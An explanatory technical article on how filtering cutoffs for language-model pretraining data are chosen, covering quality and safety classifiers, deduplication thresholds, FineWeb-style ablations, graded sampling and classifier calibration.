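# How cutoffs are chosen when training data is filtered, and how much they matter

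## What is a filtering cutoff, and where does it act?

Large language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. Most of that text comes from the web, and much of the web is poor training material, such as menus, spam, product listings and copies of the same press release. Developers therefore filter it. They score every document for language, length, repetition, quality or harm, and choose a cutoff, or threshold, at which the filter switches from keeping a document to removing it.

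The pool is the data available before a given filter runs, and the retention rate is the share of the pool that the filter keeps, measured in documents or tokens. A stricter cutoff removes more data than a looser one, whether the filter removes high-scoring or low-scoring documents. The two kinds of learned filter that matter most here are quality classifiers, which score how closely a document resembles text their builders consider good for training, and safety classifiers, which score how likely a document is to contain harmful or unwanted material.

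### One page through the pipeline

Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots running since 2007, holds a copy of a hospital web page that explains how coronavirus vaccines work. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes in unusual detail what happens to such a page and gives document counts along the way. The team started with 252.6 billion documents.

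The first step is text extraction, in which software strips out the HTML code and tries to leave only the prose. This step also uses cutoffs, most visibly with PDFs. The Olmo team dropped any PDF in which its main extraction tool failed on more than one page in 250.

Language identification comes next in most pipelines, though the Olmo team ran it later to save computing time. A small classifier scores how likely the text is to be English, and the usual cutoff is 0.65. Ettinger and colleagues used that cutoff, as did Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues in *The FineWeb Datasets*, and *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) uses it too.

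Hand-written rules come next. The Olmo rules removed documents that were too short or too long, had too few letters, or repeated themselves. One rule dropped any document that had fewer than five sentences, or in which at least 20% of the sentences looked suspicious, for instance because they had many capitalised words. *Data Processing for the OpenGPT-X Model Family* (2024) describes a similar five-sentence minimum and a rule against text in which more than half the characters are not letters. In the Olmo pipeline, the length rules removed 40% of the pool and the symbol rules another 22%. After all the rules and the language filter, 38.7 billion documents remained, about 15% of the original pool. Different rule sets keep different shares of the same material. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found that, of raw Common Crawl pages that had passed language identification, the FineWeb pipeline kept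 33.2% and the pipeline of C4, an older web dataset, kept 46.8%.

If the vaccine page passes, deduplication comes next, to check whether the hospital's sister sites carry copies of it. Removing exact copies cut the Olmo pool from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. Near-copies need a cutoff, usually on Jaccard similarity. Each document is split into short overlapping runs of words, and the similarity is the number of runs two documents share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. A lower cutoff is stricter because it treats less similar documents as copies. If two versions of the vaccine page share 850 of 1,000 distinct runs, their similarity is 0.85. Ettinger and colleagues set the cutoff at 0.80, so they would keep only one version. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report on a mid-sized model, gives a cutoff of 0.9, which would leave both in.

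The quality classifier scores the remaining documents. For Olmo 3, the developers trained one using chat conversations and question-and-answer text as good examples and ordinary web pages as bad ones. They sorted documents into 24 topics, ranked them by score within each topic, and discarded the bottom 40%. The vaccine page is therefore ranked only against other health pages. About 3.15 billion web documents contributed to the training mix, roughly one in 80 of those at the start, though the last part of that drop came from sampling as well as filtering.

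The cutoff applied to a page can also depend on its subject. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that began with 245 billion raw pages and scored them for mathematics, code and other science, in that order. The pipeline assigned each page to the first domain whose threshold it passed. It then applied a quality cutoff to English and science pages. The rules for code took effect only when a page's quality score was also low, and mathematics pages had no classifier-based filter. A page on the statistics of vaccine trials could therefore avoid the quality cutoff by scoring just above the mathematics threshold.

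Some developers add a safety classifier. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Anthropic built to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At one setting, it removed every document that scored above 0.939. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) started with a simpler method, treating a document as suspect if it contained two or more terms from a list of 6,178 drawn from papers on hazardous biology. The list includes both "coronaviruses" and "inactivated vaccine", so the hospital's page may well count as suspect. If it does, the strict version of the filter removes it, while the milder version has a classifier reread it and may keep it.

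Each cutoff acts only on the text that earlier steps kept, so a weakness in a later cutoff can go unnoticed if earlier steps remove the text that would expose it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* tested the output of Iocaine, a tool that feeds machine-generated junk to AI crawlers. Language identification removed 93.9% of the junk and the filtering rules removed the rest, so none reached the quality classifier. When the researchers ran that classifier directly on the junk, 89.7% scored above the cutoff and would have been kept.

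### The forms a cutoff takes

The simplest cutoff is a fixed score, such as 0.65 for English. The same score applies to every document, and the share of documents kept is not set in advance. Whether documents above or below the cutoff are removed depends on what the score measures. The OpenGPT-X pipeline, for example, filters adult content by perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. In this pipeline, low perplexity signals adult or harmful material, so documents that score below 5 are removed.

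With a percentile cutoff, the developer chooses what fraction of the data to keep instead of setting a minimum score. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for comparing training datasets also known as DCLM, ranks documents with a quality classifier and keeps the top 10%. This guarantees an amount of data but not its quality, because the filter keeps 10% of even a bad pool. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) keeps the top 10% of tokens rather than documents. If high-scoring documents are twice the average length, the top 10% of documents contains about 20% of the tokens, so filtering by documents keeps twice as much data as filtering by tokens.

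A percentile cutoff also works only if pages' scores vary enough. *AboutMe* (2024), a study of how filters treat different kinds of website, tried to remove the bottom 10% of pages under each of several filters. Two of the language identifiers gave so many pages identical scores that no cutoff would remove exactly 10%, so the researchers used numeric cutoffs that removed 5.2% and 8.7%.

Other filters use an ordinal scale with a few whole-number grades. Penedo and colleagues keep pages graded at least 3 out of 5 for educational value, and the Olmo team took mathematical web pages that another group's classifier had graded at least 3 out of 4. Grades are easy to explain, but they allow few possible cutoffs, and raising the cutoff by one grade can discard a large part of the pool.

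Counting blocked terms, as in *Deep Ignorance*, takes so little compute that it can be run on every document, but it is biased against long documents, which have more chances to contain two listed terms. O'Brien and colleagues also used a cutoff to build the list, including a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in their labelled biology papers were in hazardous papers.

The remaining form is random. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes a rule that draws a fresh random number for every document and keeps the document if the number exceeds one minus its quality score. The numbers come from a Pareto distribution, which yields mostly small values and now and then a large one. With the software function that OpenAI used, the chance of keeping a document with score *s* works out at

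(2 − *s*)^(−α)

where α sets how strict the rule is. OpenAI chose α = 9. A document that scores 1 always stays, one that scores 0.9 stays 42% of the time, one at 0.5 has a chance of 2.6%, and one at 0 has a chance of 1 in 512. The purpose was to take mostly high-scoring documents while still admitting some that looked unlike the classifier's good examples. *The Pile* (2021), an open dataset, adopted the rule with α = 3, which kept 24% of its web pool, because that gave the amount of data its builders needed. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) used the same rule to vary strictness step by step, discarding 41% of documents at α = 1 and 83% at α = 4.

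### Counting the mistakes

No classifier separates good from bad perfectly, so every cutoff trades one kind of mistake for another. Suppose a pool holds 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 are harmful. The base rate, the share of the pool in the class the classifier looks for, is 1%. A developer considers two cutoffs on the same safety classifier. The stricter one catches 95% of the harmful documents and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. The looser one catches 80% and wrongly flags 0.2%.

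| | Stricter cutoff | Looser cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents flagged | 9,500 | 8,000 |
| Harmless documents flagged | 19,800 | 1,980 |
| All documents flagged | 29,300 | 9,980 |
| Harmful documents missed | 500 | 2,000 |
| Recall | 95% | 80% |
| Precision | 32% | 80% |
| F1 score | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Retention rate (documents) | 97.1% | 99.0% |

Recall is the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are harmful. At the stricter cutoff, the classifier flags only one in fifty harmless documents, but two out of three removed documents are harmless because harmless documents outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1.

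The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two measures, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and developers often choose the cutoff that maximises it. Here F1 is clearly higher at the looser cutoff. But F1 gives no extra weight to either mistake, and a developer worried about weapons might willingly lose 19,800 harmless documents, 2% of the pool, so that only 500 harmful ones get through instead of 2,000. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) openly made that kind of choice for its blocklist, which targets stories and essays about AI turning against people. It aimed for 100% recall on 230 labelled examples while removing less than 10% of the training data. Since the list was designed to catch those examples, its recall on new text is probably lower.

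Precision also depends on the mix of documents in the pool. If only 1,000 of the million documents were harmful, the stricter cutoff would still catch 95% of them, but its precision would drop to under 5%. On a test set that was half harmful, its precision would be 98%. O'Brien and colleagues saw a smaller drop with their blocklist. On a test set built from labelled research papers and similar texts, precision was 58% and recall 98%. When they added web documents that the blocklist had already flagged, recall barely changed and precision fell to 44%.

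### Testing a cutoff by training models

Error rates describe only the filter, so to measure how a cutoff affects a model, researchers run an ablation, in which they train models that differ in only one choice, here the cutoff. Each model should see the same number of tokens, even though filtering leaves less data to train on. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models slightly past one epoch (a full pass over the data), so a little of the text repeated. Chen and colleagues instead drew the filtered dataset from a larger initial pool. The difference between these designs is small for a filter that removes a few per cent of the data. For one that removes 90%, they could give different results, because the first tests the cutoff together with heavy repetition and the second requires a supply of fresh text.

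Most ablations use small models because they take less compute. In the DCLM benchmark, one training run with 412 million parameters takes 26 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, and the standard run with 6.9 billion parameters takes 3,700. Comparing five cutoffs at the larger size, with one run each, would take 18,500 chip-hours. Li and colleagues tested ten ways of selecting data at several model sizes to check whether small runs predict the results of large ones. Scores at 412 million parameters had a correlation of 0.885 with scores at 6.9 billion, and scores at 1.4 billion had a correlation of 0.919.

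That is good evidence that small models can rank quite different methods, but weaker evidence that they can rank two neighbouring cutoffs, because the true gap may be no larger than the variation between runs. Li and colleagues say they could not explore this variation sufficiently. Penedo and colleagues reduce its effect by training two models on each version of the data and averaging their results. Ettinger and colleagues point out that very small models do no better than chance on some tasks, so a change of cutoff could matter a good deal for a large model but not show up in the ablation.

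### Why the number alone means nothing

O'Brien and colleagues released models from two versions of their two-stage filter, one with a classifier cutoff of 0.0105 and one with 0.5. On paper the first looks absurdly strict, as if a 1% suspicion were enough to condemn a document. In practice it removed about 5% of the data for annealing, a short late stage of pretraining on selected text. The cutoff of 0.5 removed 2%. On the main pretraining data the same classifier at the same 0.5 removed 0.94%, probably because the annealing mix contained more scientific writing. Nor does it help to set 0.0105 beside Anthropic's 0.939. The two numbers come from different classifiers with different training examples, and neither shows which developer filtered harder. (Whether such scores behave like probabilities at all is a question of calibration.)

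A classifier can be reused with a different cutoff. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a dataset of public-domain and openly licensed text, applies an adapted version of the DCLM quality classifier with an "extremely low threshold" to remove only noise, whereas Li and colleagues use their original version to select the top tenth.

A percentage cutoff, like a score cutoff, depends on the pool it is applied to. The DCLM filter keeps 10% of the documents that reach it after rules and deduplication, but the finished dataset holds only 3.8 trillion of the original 240 trillion tokens, or 1.6%. The effect of the 0.65 cutoff for English also depends on when it is applied. In the DCLM pipeline, only 24.3% of a raw Common Crawl sample passes language identification. The Olmo team copied this filter but ran it after most of its rules, and it removed just 2.4% of the original pool, presumably because the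 rules had already removed most of the pages it would have caught.

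## How do dataset builders choose a quality cutoff?

Dataset builders copy cutoffs from earlier datasets, read them off histograms of scores, compare small models trained on several versions of the data, or decide how much text they need and cut wherever they reach that amount. There is no theory for deriving specific values, such as a minimum score of 0.65 for English text or a grade of 3 for educational pages. Only comparing trained models shows whether a cutoff helps, and the result may not hold for the larger model the developer means to build.

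FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token English dataset that the AI company Hugging Face released in 2024, is the best-documented case, and its builders used nearly all of these procedures. Penedo and colleagues published the code, the failed experiments and the more than 70 small models they trained. Training them took about 80,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s.

### Inheriting a number

FineWeb's first cutoffs came from other datasets. The team took part of its setup, including the minimum language score of 0.65, from RefinedWeb, an earlier web dataset. It also adopted the quality and repetition rules of MassiveText, the dataset behind DeepMind's Gopher model, without changing their cutoffs. About 36 trillion tokens passed these filters.

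The team found that a model trained on the filtered text beat one trained on the unfiltered text. But they compared the whole bundle of rules with no rules at all, so the test could not show whether a language score cutoff of 0.60 or 0.75 would have worked better.

The team was more careful with the rules of C4, the older web dataset, and trained models to test the main ones separately. One rule drops every line that does not end in a punctuation mark. It gave the largest single improvement on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, but it removed around 30% of all tokens. The other C4 rules together removed about 7% and gave better results than the punctuation rule alone. The team kept those and rejected the punctuation rule because it removed too much text.

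A developer can also end up with a cutoff without choosing it, by downloading a dataset that has already been filtered. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for working out which texts a model trained on, lists the training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Its general web text was the finished DCLM dataset, which keeps the top 10% of documents. Anyone who wants a looser cutoff has to go back to the unfiltered pool. The OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters went through the training mix once, while the 32-billion-parameter model needed more tokens than the mix contained and went through it one and a half times.

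### Reading histograms

The FineWeb team had no existing cutoffs to copy for the filtering rules it devised itself, so it needed a better and a worse dataset to compare. The worse one came from a failed experiment in which the team deduplicated all 96 Common Crawl snapshots together, from newest to oldest. This removed as much as 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots. The team then trained one model on the text that remained in a 2013 snapshot and another on text that had been removed, and the second model did better. The remaining text included more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages, perhaps because such pages are less likely to reappear in later snapshots. The team could therefore compare this version of the snapshot with a better one that had been deduplicated only against itself.

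The FineWeb team computed more than 50 statistics, such as average line length and the share of repeated text, on a better and a worse version of their dataset. Hugging Face's blog post *FineWeb* adds that they concentrated on statistics with a large Wasserstein distance between the two versions. This distance measures how far one distribution would have to shift to match the other. They then plotted each statistic's histogram for both versions and looked for a range of values in which the worse version had more documents.

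For example, the worse version had many more pages where the share of lines ending in punctuation was below 0.12, so 0.12 became a candidate cutoff. The pages it removed were mostly short lists or bits of page layout such as "Home" and "Sign up". At this stage the cutoff is based on looking at a plot, and someone else might have chosen 0.10 or 0.15 from the same plot.

The procedure produced 16 candidate cutoffs according to the paper and 17 according to the blog. The team tested them by training models with 1.71 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens each, and kept three of the cutoffs.

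| Statistic | Page removed if | Tokens removed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of lines ending in punctuation | 0.12 or less | 10.14% |
| Share of characters in duplicated lines | 0.1 or more | 12.47% |
| Share of lines shorter than 30 characters | 0.67 or more | 3.73% |

Together, the three rules removed about 22% of tokens, which is less than the sum of the rows because some pages broke more than one rule. The average test score rose by about 1%.

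Two of these figures differ elsewhere in the paper. Its list of tested filters gives the cutoff for duplicated lines as 0.01, not 0.1, and 0.01 looks more plausible. According to Hugging Face, duplicated lines made up about 0.6% of characters in the better versions of two old snapshots. At that average, at most 6% of the text could come from pages where the share reaches 10%, but the rule removed twice that. The removal figure comes from a 2019 snapshot, so this comparison isn't conclusive. The same list says the 0.67 cutoff for short lines removed 3.37% of tokens and a looser cutoff of 0.69 removed 3.73%. A looser cutoff cannot remove more, so the two percentages are probably swapped in the list, and the 3.73% in the table above is likely right.

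The training runs may not be precise enough to justify the exact cutoffs. Nearly all the candidates scored between 42.0 and 42.9 on the average of eight tests. Each result is the mean of two runs, and the paper gives no error bars. For a few statistics, the team tried several cutoffs. Requiring an average of at least five words per line scored 42.39, seven scored 42.56 and nine scored 42.27. The apparent peak at seven could easily be noise, since the gaps are only two or three tenths of a point. Removing more text didn't reliably raise the score either. A rule against pages dominated by a few repeated phrases removed 57% of tokens and scored 42.58, while a rule against pages with many very short lines removed 2.5% and scored 42.61.

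The runs give decent evidence that the three rules help when applied together, but much weaker evidence for choosing 0.12 over nearby values. The evaluation is also somewhat circular, because the team chose the filters by their average score on eight tests and then used the same tests to show that FineWeb beat other datasets.

### Sweeping the grades

FineWeb-Edu is a much stricter selection from FineWeb, meant to keep only educational pages. Its team started with a scale and tried several cutoffs on it.

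They first had Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren. The instructions add a point for each criterion a page meets. A page earns its third point if it suits educational use and introduces ideas from the school curriculum, even if it is incomplete or contains some irrelevant material. The team aimed the instructions at school level so that the model would not favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts. They set the minimum grade at 3, rather than 4 or 5, which still let some advanced pages through.

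Grading 15 trillion tokens this way would have cost too much, so the team trained a cheaper substitute. A small embedding model turns each page into a list of numbers, and a linear regression predicts Llama's grade from them. The team trained the regression on 410,000 of the graded pages and held back the other 50,000 to check it. Grading all of FineWeb with this substitute still took 6,000 chip-hours. The regression outputs a decimal, which the team rounded to a whole number before applying the cutoff of 3, so the effective cutoff is a raw score of about 2.5.

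With a minimum grade of 3, the classifier had an F1 score of 82% on the held-back pages. That score was calculated against Llama's grades, so it measures how well the small classifier imitates Llama at that cutoff, not whether 3 is the right cutoff.

To choose the cutoff, the team trained models on pages graded at least 2, at least 3 and at least 4, and compared them with a model trained on unfiltered FineWeb. A minimum of 3 gave the best average score. The blog post adds that cutoffs above 3 improved results on tests of knowledge and reasoning but clearly lowered scores on HellaSwag and PIQA, a test of physical common sense. A team that cared only about exam-style knowledge could have chosen 4 based on the same results.

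Sources disagree on how long these models trained. Penedo and colleagues give 28 billion tokens, while the blog post gives 8 billion from a single 2024 snapshot and warns that this snapshot may not represent the whole dataset. A longer run of 350 billion tokens confirmed that a minimum grade of 3 beats unfiltered FineWeb, except for a slight loss on HellaSwag. That run did not test other minimum grades, so the choice of 3 over 2 or 4 is based on the short runs.

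The cutoff of 3 removed 92% of FineWeb and left 1.3 trillion tokens, with a larger share about school subjects and a smaller share about business and entertainment. A cutoff of 2 had also done well, so Hugging Face released that version too, as fineweb-edu-score-2, and left users to choose between them. The second version holds 5.4 trillion tokens, about four times as many, though its cutoff is only one grade lower on a six-point scale.

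### Cutoffs for other languages

English cutoffs do not work well for other languages. German words are longer than English ones and Chinese words are shorter, so the same word-length rule has a different effect in each language. Language classifiers also give lower scores to languages that have a close relative. Earlier multilingual datasets mostly used the same cutoff for every language. mC4 required a language score of 0.7, and CC-100 required 0.5.

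In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to set a separate cutoff for each of more than 1,000 languages. They could not train models for every language, so they picked nine, including Arabic, Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. For each one, they trained models at a series of language-score cutoffs, each removing another 5% of the data. The best cutoffs were above 0.8 for Arabic and Russian but around 0.3 for Swahili, where even that low cutoff removed almost 65% of the data.

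The team then looked for a formula that would land near the best values without any training, and settled on

cutoff = max{0.3, min{0.9, median − standard deviation}}

where the median and standard deviation describe the scores of all documents labelled as that language. Suppose a language has a median score of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Its cutoff is 0.85. For a language with a median of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the subtraction gives 0.20, and the formula raises it to the floor of 0.3. For most of the nine languages, the formula gave a cutoff in the range where models had done best. For the hundreds of others it is an extrapolation.

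The hand-written rules needed a similar translation. Take FineWeb's rule that at least 12% of a page's lines should end in punctuation. The team compared five ways to carry such a number into another language:

- use the English number unchanged
- place the cutoff as many standard deviations from the mean as it is in English
- remove the same fraction of text as the rule removes in English
- remove exactly 10% of a reference text
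- scale the English number by the ratio of the two languages' medians

They skipped any combination that removed none of the data or more than 75% of it, and compared the rest by training 207 models on 29 billion tokens each.

The best method depended on the set of rules. For FineWeb's own rules, it was to choose a cutoff that would remove 10% of the language's Wikipedia. For the MassiveText quality rules, it was to match the fraction removed in English, again measured on Wikipedia. For the repetition rules, it was to match the English cutoff's distance from the mean, measured on crawled text. The ranking averages results over nine languages, so another method may work better for a particular language.

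Penedo and colleagues then tested the finished pipeline on five languages they had not used to make these choices, including German and Japanese. This was a fairer test than the one used for the English FineWeb. Across all 14 languages, including the original nine, their data beat earlier multilingual datasets in 11. In some cases, a dataset tuned by hand for a single language still did better.

In *Judging Quality Across Languages*, Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) extended FineWeb-Edu's educational grading to 35 European languages with a method they call JQL. They trained three small graders, each on labels from a different language model. The three ranked pages similarly, but the one trained on labels from Google's Gemma gave higher grades than the other two, so a fixed minimum grade of 3 would keep a different amount of text depending on the grader.

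They set each grader's cutoff as a percentile instead of a grade. A page stays only if all three graders place it above their own 60th percentile, or above the 70th in the stricter version. Requiring all three to agree removes more pages than one grader's cutoff would. At the 70th percentile, three graders in perfect agreement would keep 30% of pages, and three unrelated ones would keep only 2.7%. The rank correlations between the graders were above 0.87, so the real share is probably much closer to 30%.

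Ali and colleagues tested cutoffs at the 60th and 70th percentiles by training 2-billion-parameter models in 13 languages, with FineWeb2's rule-based filters as the baseline. The 60th percentile kept 4.8% more tokens than the baseline and improved the final result, measured by the probability the model gave to correct answers, by 4.6%. The 70th kept 15.8% fewer tokens and improved it by 7.2%. The stricter cutoff did better, but they tested only two, so the best one may be stricter still. They conclude, more modestly, that percentiles let a developer trade quality against quantity directly. This trade-off matters most for languages with little text.

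### Working back from the amount of text

Dataset builders sometimes choose a cutoff that leaves them enough data. The Pile set the strictness of its random filter this way, and FineWeb rejected C4's punctuation rule because it removed too much data.

*TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Google that combines a token target with cutoffs read from histograms, and applies the cutoffs to clusters of similar documents. The method arranges all the text in a tree, with broad clusters near the top that split into narrower ones below. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades up to 100 samples from a cluster on a scale from 0 to 5. If the average is high enough, the method marks the whole cluster as good, and if it is low enough, as bad. If the average falls in between, the method samples each of the smaller clusters one level down. As a result,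 Gemini had to grade less than 10% of the text.

The method needs two cutoffs, one for keeping clusters and one for discarding them. To choose these, the researchers had Gemini grade 100,000 pieces of text from each dataset and looked at how the grades were spread. With the FineWeb-Edu instructions, most grades were low, so they kept clusters that averaged at least 1 and discarded those that averaged 0.5 or below. With instructions about general quality, they kept clusters that averaged at least 3 and discarded those that averaged 1 or below. A cluster that averaged exactly 1 would therefore be kept under the FineWeb-Edu instructions but discarded under the general ones.

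For the training runs, the researchers then took the highest-scoring documents from each of three datasets until they had 172 billion tokens per dataset. That is about 4% of their deduplicated copy of FineWeb, half of The Pile and 99% of C4. The selection must therefore have left out almost nothing from C4, unless they repeated some documents.

Models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters did 1% to 5% better when trained on the filtered data than on a random sample. These runs support the method as a whole, but they do not test the two cutoffs, because every run with a given set of instructions used the same two.

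### Replacing the cutoff with graded sampling

A hard cutoff treats a page just above the line the same as the best page in the pool, and a page just below it the same as spam. OpenAI used an early alternative for GPT-3, a random rule that keeps a document with score *s* with probability (2 − *s*)^(−α).

Suppose a pool has 900 pages that score 0.1 and 100 that score 0.9. With α at 9, the rule keeps about three of the low-scoring pages and 42 of the high-scoring ones, so roughly one kept page in 16 is low-scoring. A hard cutoff at 0.5 would keep all 100 high-scoring pages and none of the others. OpenAI's rule gives up more than half of the high-scoring pages for a little variety, which makes sense only if such pages are plentiful. OpenAI chose this value of α by matching the distribution of the kept pages' scores to that of WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, rather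 than by comparing trained models.

Recent datasets also repeat their best documents. Ettinger and colleagues give the example of a developer who needs 250 billion tokens and has a pool of 1 trillion. An ordinary cutoff would keep the top quarter. The Olmo team got better results by including several copies of the top 5% and filling the rest of the target with single copies of the next-best text. Three copies of the top 5%, for example, supply 150 billion tokens. The remaining 100 billion come from the next 10% of the pool, and the developer discards everything below the top 15%. Repeating the best text therefore makes the cutoff stricter when the target is fixed.

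For Olmo 3, the team divided each of its 24 web topics into 20 quality bands and drew a curve for each topic showing how many copies of the text to include at each quality level. An ordinary cutoff would make the curve jump from zero to one, but the Olmo curves rise gradually. In the published example, the bottom 40% of text gets no copies and the top 5% gets seven. The average number of copies determines how much text the topic supplies. If a topic has 100 billion tokens and the training mix needs 120 billion, the average must be 1.2. Seven copies of the top 5% contribute 0.35, so the middle 55% must contribute the other 0.85, which takes about one and a half copies of that text on average.

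In this scheme, the team chose the amount of text per topic by training many tiny models, with 30 million parameters each, on different mixes. It set the limit of seven copies empirically, and compared repetition with an ordinary cutoff in separate experiments where data was scarce. For each topic, it searched for a curve that satisfied the topic's share, the total number of tokens and the limit on copies.

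FineWeb2 also repeats documents, but it uses its filters to estimate quality. During deduplication, Penedo and colleagues kept one copy of each document and recorded how many there had been. They then grouped documents by that number and measured the share of each group that the filters removed. In French and most other languages they examined, the filters removed the largest shares of documents with no duplicates or a great many, and the smallest share of those in between. Documents in the group with the lowest removal rate appear ten times in the final data. Those in groups with a removal rate above the overall average appear once, and the rest fall between.

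An earlier scheme by other researchers gave the most copies to the most duplicated pages, which the FineWeb2 team found were generally poor. The team's own weighting generally improved results in training runs of 350 billion tokens. It also makes the filters' cutoffs matter more, because if a cutoff wrongly removes good pages from a group, the surviving pages in that group also get fewer copies.

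## Do classifier scores mean what they seem to say?

A score of 0.9 often doesn't mean a 90% chance that a document is good, harmful, or whatever else the classifier is meant to detect, because developers train many filters on an artificial mix of text in which the target class is far more common than on the web. Whether this matters depends on how the developer uses the score. Halving every score wouldn't change the Olmo team's quality bands, which depend only on the order of the documents, but it would make OpenAI's random rule for GPT-3, which uses the scores themselves, remove most of the documents it used to keep.

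### Measuring calibration

A classifier is calibrated if, among all the documents it scores *s*, the share that truly belong to the target class is *s*. In symbols,

P(y = 1 | score = s) = s

where y = 1 means that the document belongs to the class. Of 1,000 documents scored 0.8, about 800 should belong. Calibration is a different thing from telling documents apart. If 1% of a pool is harmful, a classifier that gives every document a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated and useless as a filter.

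Few documents share exactly the same score, so researchers sort them into bins and compare each bin's average score with the share of its documents that truly belong. A reliability diagram plots the second number against the first. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean that the scores are too high. The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by the number of documents in each bin:

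ECE = Σ (documents in bin ÷ all documents) × |true share − average score|

Here is an invented safety classifier, tested on 10,000 documents.

| Average score in bin | Documents | Truly harmful | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9,000 | 1% | 0.04 | 0.036 |
| 0.50 | 800 | 20% | 0.30 | 0.024 |
| 0.90 | 200 | 60% | 0.30 | 0.006 |

The ECE is only 0.066, or 6.6%, even though the top bin, where a developer might well put the cutoff, is off by 30 points. That bin contributes less than a tenth of the ECE. Most documents in a web pool score near zero on a safety classifier, so they dominate the average. For choosing a cutoff, the part of the diagram around that cutoff is more useful than the ECE.

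Many studies measure calibration slightly differently, by comparing a model's confidence in its own verdict with how often the verdict is right. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses this method. A harm score of 0.05 then counts as 95% confidence that the text is safe.

### Why scores are not probabilities

Developers often train a classifier on equal numbers of good and bad examples so that it learns both classes well. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026) sampled 100,000 good documents per language and as many ordinary ones, and the DCLM classifier's training set was also balanced. A classifier trained this way scores documents as if half of all documents were good, but the share on the web is far lower.

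The bad examples also affect the score. Turki and colleagues drew theirs at random from FineWeb2, assuming that a random web page is mostly boilerplate, chat or noise, but some of those pages are good. Suppose a training set has 100 good examples and 100 random pages, and 20 of the random pages are indistinguishable from the good examples. Of these 120 similar documents, 100 are labelled good and 20 bad, so even a perfect classifier would give each one a score of 100/120, or 0.83.

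Turki and colleagues also tried bad examples that were harder to recognize, taken from between the 50th and 75th percentiles of a first classifier's scores. These pages tend to be fluent but not very informative. A classifier trained against them can give a page a different score than the first classifier did. In French, models trained on the pages selected this way averaged 41.7% on the test questions, up from 40.9%. That gain is no larger than the 0.8% shift the researchers saw from changing only the random seed used to sample the classifier's training data.

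*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) defines a document's quality score as how likely the classifier is to identify it as a member of the high-quality set, so a document can score well by resembling that set only superficially. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) reformatted documents in the style of Wikipedia and found that the change would reverse the FineWeb-Edu classifier's decision for about 7% of them, letting in pages it would otherwise have excluded.

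A classifier trained on a language model's labels can at best predict the label that model would give, so it also picks up the model's tendencies. This is why the three graders that Ali and colleagues trained gave different grades. In *FinerWeb-10BT*, Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini label individual lines of web text and noticed that it sometimes marked mild expressions such as "shut up" as toxic.

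Human labels don't fully solve this problem. Ali and colleagues trained 15 people to grade the educational value of 511 English documents from 0 to 5, with three people grading each document. At least two of the three gave the same grade for 78.5% of the documents, but for 14%, the highest and lowest grades differed by more than two points. If trained readers disagree this much, there is no single true share of educational pages for a score to match.

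### Correcting for the base rate

The balanced training set is the easiest of these problems to fix. Suppose a certain kind of text makes up 9% of harmful documents and 1% of harmless ones. A training set with 10,000 documents of each class contains 900 harmful and 100 harmless examples of it, so a classifier calibrated on that set scores it 0.9. A pool of 1,000,000 documents with a base rate of 1% also contains 10,000 harmful documents, but 990,000 harmless ones, so it has 900 harmful examples of this text and 9,900 harmless ones. The chance that any one of these examples is harmful is 900/10,800, or 8.3%.

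The general formula comes from Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite. The odds that a document is harmful are the odds before anyone looks at it, multiplied by how many times more common such text is among harmful documents than among harmless ones. In a balanced set the starting odds are 1, so the classifier's own odds, s/(1 − s), equal that multiplier. In a pool with base rate π, the starting odds are π/(1 − π). The odds that a document with score *s* is harmful are therefore

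p/(1 − p) = s/(1 − s) × π/(1 − π)

and solving for *p* gives

p = πs / (πs + (1 − π)(1 − s))

| Score on balanced data | Probability at a 10% base rate | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

If 1% of the documents in the pool are harmful, a document must score 0.99 to have a 50% chance of being harmful. A document that scores 0.5 is no more likely to be harmful than one picked at random from the pool.

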